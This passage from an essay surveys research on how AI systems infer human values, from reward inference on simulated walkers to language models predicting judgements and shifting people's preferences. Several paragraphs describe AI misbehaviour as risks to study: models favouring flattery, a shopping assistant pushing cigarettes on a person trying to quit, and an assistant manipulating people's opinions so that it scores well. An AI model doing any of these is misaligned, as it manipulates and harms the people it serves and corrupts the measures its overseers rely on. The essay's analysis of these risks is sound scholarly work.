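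Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to model how simulated walkers plan. The walkers moved around random grids with seven rewarding or unpleasant squares, and some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could calculate what share of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards. The table gives averages over twelve kinds of walker.

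| What the network had to go on | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| An assumption that walkers plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| An assumption that walkers make random errors, with worse errors less likely | 79.7% |
| The true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 examples | 89.5% |
| A near-rational starting point, which it could then adjust | 86.4% |
| Neither known rewards nor a near-rational starting point | 2.6% |

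The last row illustrates the impossibility theorem. The network did well only if it started with the assumption that people mostly act sensibly, or if it was given their goals in some cases. Otherwise, it couldn't distinguish the walkers' goals from the opposite of those goals. Nadia's sister has both advantages.

Shah and colleagues were less encouraged than a reader of the table might expect, because a neural network plans only approximately. When they replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed rationality, they recovered 98% of the reward for rational walkers, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact planner also did better for every biased walker that never acted at random. But for two of the six kinds of walker that sometimes acted at random, it recovered only about 9%. Real people are erratic as well as biased, so this comparison may understate the value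 of learning.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples in which the rewards are known. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah's grids. It could even learn from gestures. In a simulated task, a robot arm reached towards the place where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed about 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

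The simulator supplies the known rewards for a robot arm, but somebody would have to label each of Nadia's evenings as something she wanted or a lapse, using their own model of her. The normative assumption would then be in the labels instead of the planner. The network should learn labels from well-chosen judges if people's models define her values, but if her values are a fact, it will learn the judges' mistakes along with their insights.

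Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Hong and others that, when actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the assumed model of how people choose can cause an enormous error in the inferred rewards. That is a worst case, but even a correct model can go out of date. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), an algorithm starts with a correct estimate of how a person weighs evidence, but the estimate becomes wrong as the person learns. For example, if Nadia learns to leave her cigarettes at work, an assistant whose model of her weakness was once accurate may misread her later choices.

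### Predicting human judgements

In 2019, Armstrong thought human empathy was easy to use but very hard to write into code. Programmers still haven't done it, but they no longer need to, because people constantly explain each other in writing and language models learn from it. It is not yet clear how much the models have learned. A model may predict well what people would say about Nadia but have no usable representation of her values, or it may have one and not act on it.

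Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested how well language models from 2024 predict people's choices and how well they infer from a choice what a person likes. To test prediction, they used nearly 10,000 choices between gambles. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what a person would do, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble that pays more on average. People's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. To test inference, they showed the models which set of objects somebody had chosen and asked what that person liked. GPT-4o's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with people's answers.

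These results are consistent because people also expect others to be more rational than they are. GPT-4o had learned how people interpret each other, including this common mistake, better than it had learned how they behave. Developers have since replaced these models several times, so the exact figures are out of date, but they show that a model can learn one better than the other.

Whether 0.97 is a good result depends on what values are. If Nadia's values are a fact about her, a machine that shares people's mistaken expectations will misread her in the same cases her friends do. If people's models of her define her values, the machine is very close to being right. In Lewis's version, shared principles define wanting but individual verdicts can be wrong, so a defender of it would still want to know whether the machine had learned the principles or only the usual verdicts.

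*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes language models misinterpreting a choice. Researchers told the models that people had chosen "28 Tenits over 26 Tanas", two invented currencies. The choice doesn't show that anyone likes Tenits better, since 28 is also the larger number. Yet GPT-4o inferred a preference for Tenits every time, and the models then favoured that currency in their own choices.

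People may also disagree so much that there is little for a machine to predict. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), human raters of chatbot responses agreed with each other at only 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An automatic judge agreed with them at 0.21. If we treat these figures as rough correlations, a judge that matched the raters' consensus perfectly would agree with a single rater at only about √0.10, or 0.32. The automatic judge was therefore closer to the consensus than a typical rater was. But agreement of 0.10 is a weak basis for a definition of values that relies on a shared way of interpreting each other.

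Developers usually deal with disagreement by pooling many people's answers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the result depends on whom they ask and how they combine the answers, so it isn't a neutral "human preference". Armstrong's β also leaves those choices open.

### Representing values

Psychologists often arrange ten broad values in a circle, with compatible ones next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. For example, people who care a lot about power tend to care less about everyone's welfare. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) told seven language models to imagine being a person who held one of these values strongly, then gave them psychological questionnaires. The simulated populations reproduced the human circle with a similarity of roughly 0.8 out of 1. The links between values and behaviour, such as giving to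 charity, matched the human ones less closely, with an average correlation of 0.59.

The models were probably trained on psychology texts that describe this circle, which may explain some of the match. The instructions also specified which value to adopt, whereas an assistant has to infer what Nadia values.

*How Well Can a Large Language Model Infer the Value Representations*, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICLR, comes closer to this task. One copy of a model writes a text expressing a value in a particular kind of relationship, such as one based on sharing, authority or trade. Another copy reads the text and names the value. Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral models all did well. They had the most trouble with self-enhancement (wanting power and success), especially in relationships based on sharing. That seems hard for people too, since relatives and close friends often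 hide their ambitions from each other. But two copies of a model have learned from the same data and may recognise each other's habits of phrasing. Nadia doesn't share those habits, and she isn't trying to express one value at a time.

A study of politeness tests how models balance several values. If a friend bakes a cake that deserves one star out of five, people who want to be both honest and kind often call it "not amazing". Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a psychological theory in which speakers choose the remark with the highest

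a × information + b × kindness + c × impression

Here a, b and c are weights. "Information" is how well the remark conveys the speaker's real opinion, and "kindness" is how good it makes the listener feel. "Impression" is how well it convinces the listener that the speaker strikes a particular balance between the two. To choose a remark, the speaker therefore has to model how the listener models the speaker's values, so this is a small mathematical example of mutual modelling.

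Murthy and colleagues fitted the weights to answers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, and compared them with weights earlier researchers had fitted to people. When told to be informative, kind or both, the models changed their weight on information much as people did. Their weights on kindness and impression didn't follow the human pattern, and the instructions changed those weights far more than they changed people's. When told to make someone feel good, the models put a lot of weight on seeming kind and little on information or actual kindness. The researchers had predicted this pattern for flattery.

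So the models matched people least well on the social parts of the theory, including the part that requires mutual modelling. However, the models only chose among eight short remarks, and Murthy and colleagues accept that a theory built for people may not describe a language model's goals well.

### Acting on values

A model can also make the same choice as a person for a different reason. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 language models 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a routine errand. According to the theory they tested, people pay more attention to quality and less to price when they think of a purchase as a treat. The models chose the expensive product more than twice as often when it was presented as a treat, as the theory predicts. But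 when the researchers varied prices and quality to see what drove the choices, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt showed both changes in attention. Larger models did not reliably fit the theory better.

Armstrong's agents H and H′ likewise offer identical prices for chocolate but value different things. Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human choice rather than with people's answers to the same questions, so some of the mismatch could come from the theory. Still, an assistant that chooses as Nadia would in familiar cases may depart from her wishes when prices or circumstances change. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, where people tend to make mistakes.

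Researchers who study a language model's values face the same problem as an assistant studying Nadia's. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told what to care about and then played games in which their choices didn't always fit those instructions. An account that allowed for different preferences and imperfect decisions predicted new choices better than one that assumed the models perfectly pursued the preferences they were given. The mismatch could still mean that the models didn't fully act on their instructions, that the games couldn't distinguish between the preferences, or that the assumed theory of choice was wrong.

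Knowing somebody's values may also make little difference to what a model does. In a test in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, 51 people used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate how strongly chatbot responses expressed various values. Personalising the responses raised the ratings of the targeted values by only 0.19 points. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) examines cases in which extra reasoning fails to align a model's actions with its stated values. A shopping assistant could describe Nadia's struggle with smoking perfectly and still offer her a discount on cigarettes, because its developer trained it to increase sales.

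### A target that moves

If people's models of each other define their values, a widely used AI can change the definition without anyone intending it. People already ask chatbots for advice about their partners, relatives and colleagues, and the answers may affect how they see those people.

Suppose Nadia's friends rate her wish to stop at 0.8 and an assistant rates it at 0.6. The friends talk to the assistant, the developer retrains it on what they say, and both sides move to 0.7. The assistant's error, which was 0.2, is now zero measured against the friends' current opinion, but 0.1 measured against their original one. An evaluation that used only current opinions would give the assistant a perfect score, although half of the drop in error came from the assistant changing the friends' opinion.

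This problem arises only on the definitional view, since an AI can't change a fact about Nadia just by changing what her sister believes.

People's willingness to interpret each other can change too. A comment on *anthropomorphisation vs value learning type 1 vs type 2* argues that using empathy is partly a decision. Someone who is hurting another person finds empathising with them painful, and so has a reason to stop empathising. An AI that discouraged people from empathising with some group would change the judgements that are supposed to define that group's values.

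*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites some evidence that ordinary software already has effects like this. In a randomised study before the 2018 US elections, people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised. People's models of their opponents are probably part of polarisation, though not all of it.

Kanwal and Tran think AI will inevitably influence what people want, so they try to limit its influence. They divide preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. At time t, let θₜ be all of a person's preferences, bₜ the person's beliefs and xₜ the state of the world. The AI takes an action aₜ within an interaction design mₜ, which covers things like the order in which it presents options. Then

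(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

which means that everything on the right affects the probabilities of what comes next. In most value learning, a person's preferences stay fixed while the AI acts. Here, offering Nadia a cigarette tonight can change what she wants tomorrow.

In this model, the AI tries to improve a person's well-being over time, subject to five limits:

- It shouldn't create lasting conflict between the layers of the person's preferences.
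- The person should endorse the result at the end.
- It shouldn't change the person's preferences too much or too fast.
- It shouldn't make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran think people construct their preferences, but the AI they propose targets a person's "true experienced well-being", which it has to estimate from imperfect evidence. Their proposal therefore still depends on a fact about what is good for people.

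The limit on changing preferences compares two possible futures, one in which the AI follows its policy π and one in which it follows a baseline policy π₀, such as intervening as little as possible. The AI's influence at time t is the distance between the average preferences in the two futures:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

Kanwal and Tran limit both the total of Δ(t) over time and its size at each moment. They describe the second limit as one on speed, but it would allow a sudden jump that was small enough. Their use of averages is a larger problem. Suppose that without the AI, Nadia's wish to stop would stay at 0.5, and that the AI is equally likely to push it to 0.1 or 0.9. The average is still 0.5, so the measured influence is zero. Measuring the distance between the distributions of outcomes with and without the AI would fix this.

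### Holding the target still

One reply to the moving target problem is to rely on meta-preferences, which here are people's views about how others may change them. Nadia might welcome a reminder in the evening but object to an assistant that made her feel guilty. An AI that respected such wishes couldn't treat every change of mind it caused as a success.

But an AI can also change meta-preferences. In their endorsement test, Kanwal and Tran judge the whole process by the preferences the person has at the end. An assistant that talked Nadia into being a contented smoker, happy to have been persuaded, would pass. Their other limits might prevent this, but Kanwal and Tran wrote those limits themselves and accept that others would also be reasonable.

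Another reply is that developers could record how people interpret each other now and judge the AI by that record, even if opinions change later. The AI would then gain nothing by persuading anyone.

Using people's models from a fixed date also preserves whatever was wrong with them. Kanwal and Tran warn that a snapshot may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments, and that existing preferences can reflect addiction or discrimination. A record of the prevailing models in Louisiana in 1851 would have included Cartwright's view that people who escaped from slavery were ill. Even a good record would become less useful as life changed, because people's models of each other broadly agree only over a limited range of situations.

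Comparing the AI's effects with a baseline doesn't require people's views to stay fixed, because opinions can change in the baseline future too. But nobody can observe that future, and the choice of baseline affects the verdict. Kanwal and Tran suggest, for example, that an AI tutor might be compared with a human tutor instead of no tutor. They also describe a stricter rule by Carroll and colleagues, under which an AI may act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences being considered. Inaction always satisfies this rule, but often few other choices would. Even telling Nadia about a new treatment for addiction might break it if one of those sets belonged to a contented smoker who would rather not have heard about the treatment.

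A designer could instead require Nadia's approval both before and after a change. That would stop an assistant from talking her into being happy to smoke if she objected beforehand. But the rule would also block some changes that people are later glad of. For example, someone who despises their neighbours may refuse in advance to be talked out of it.
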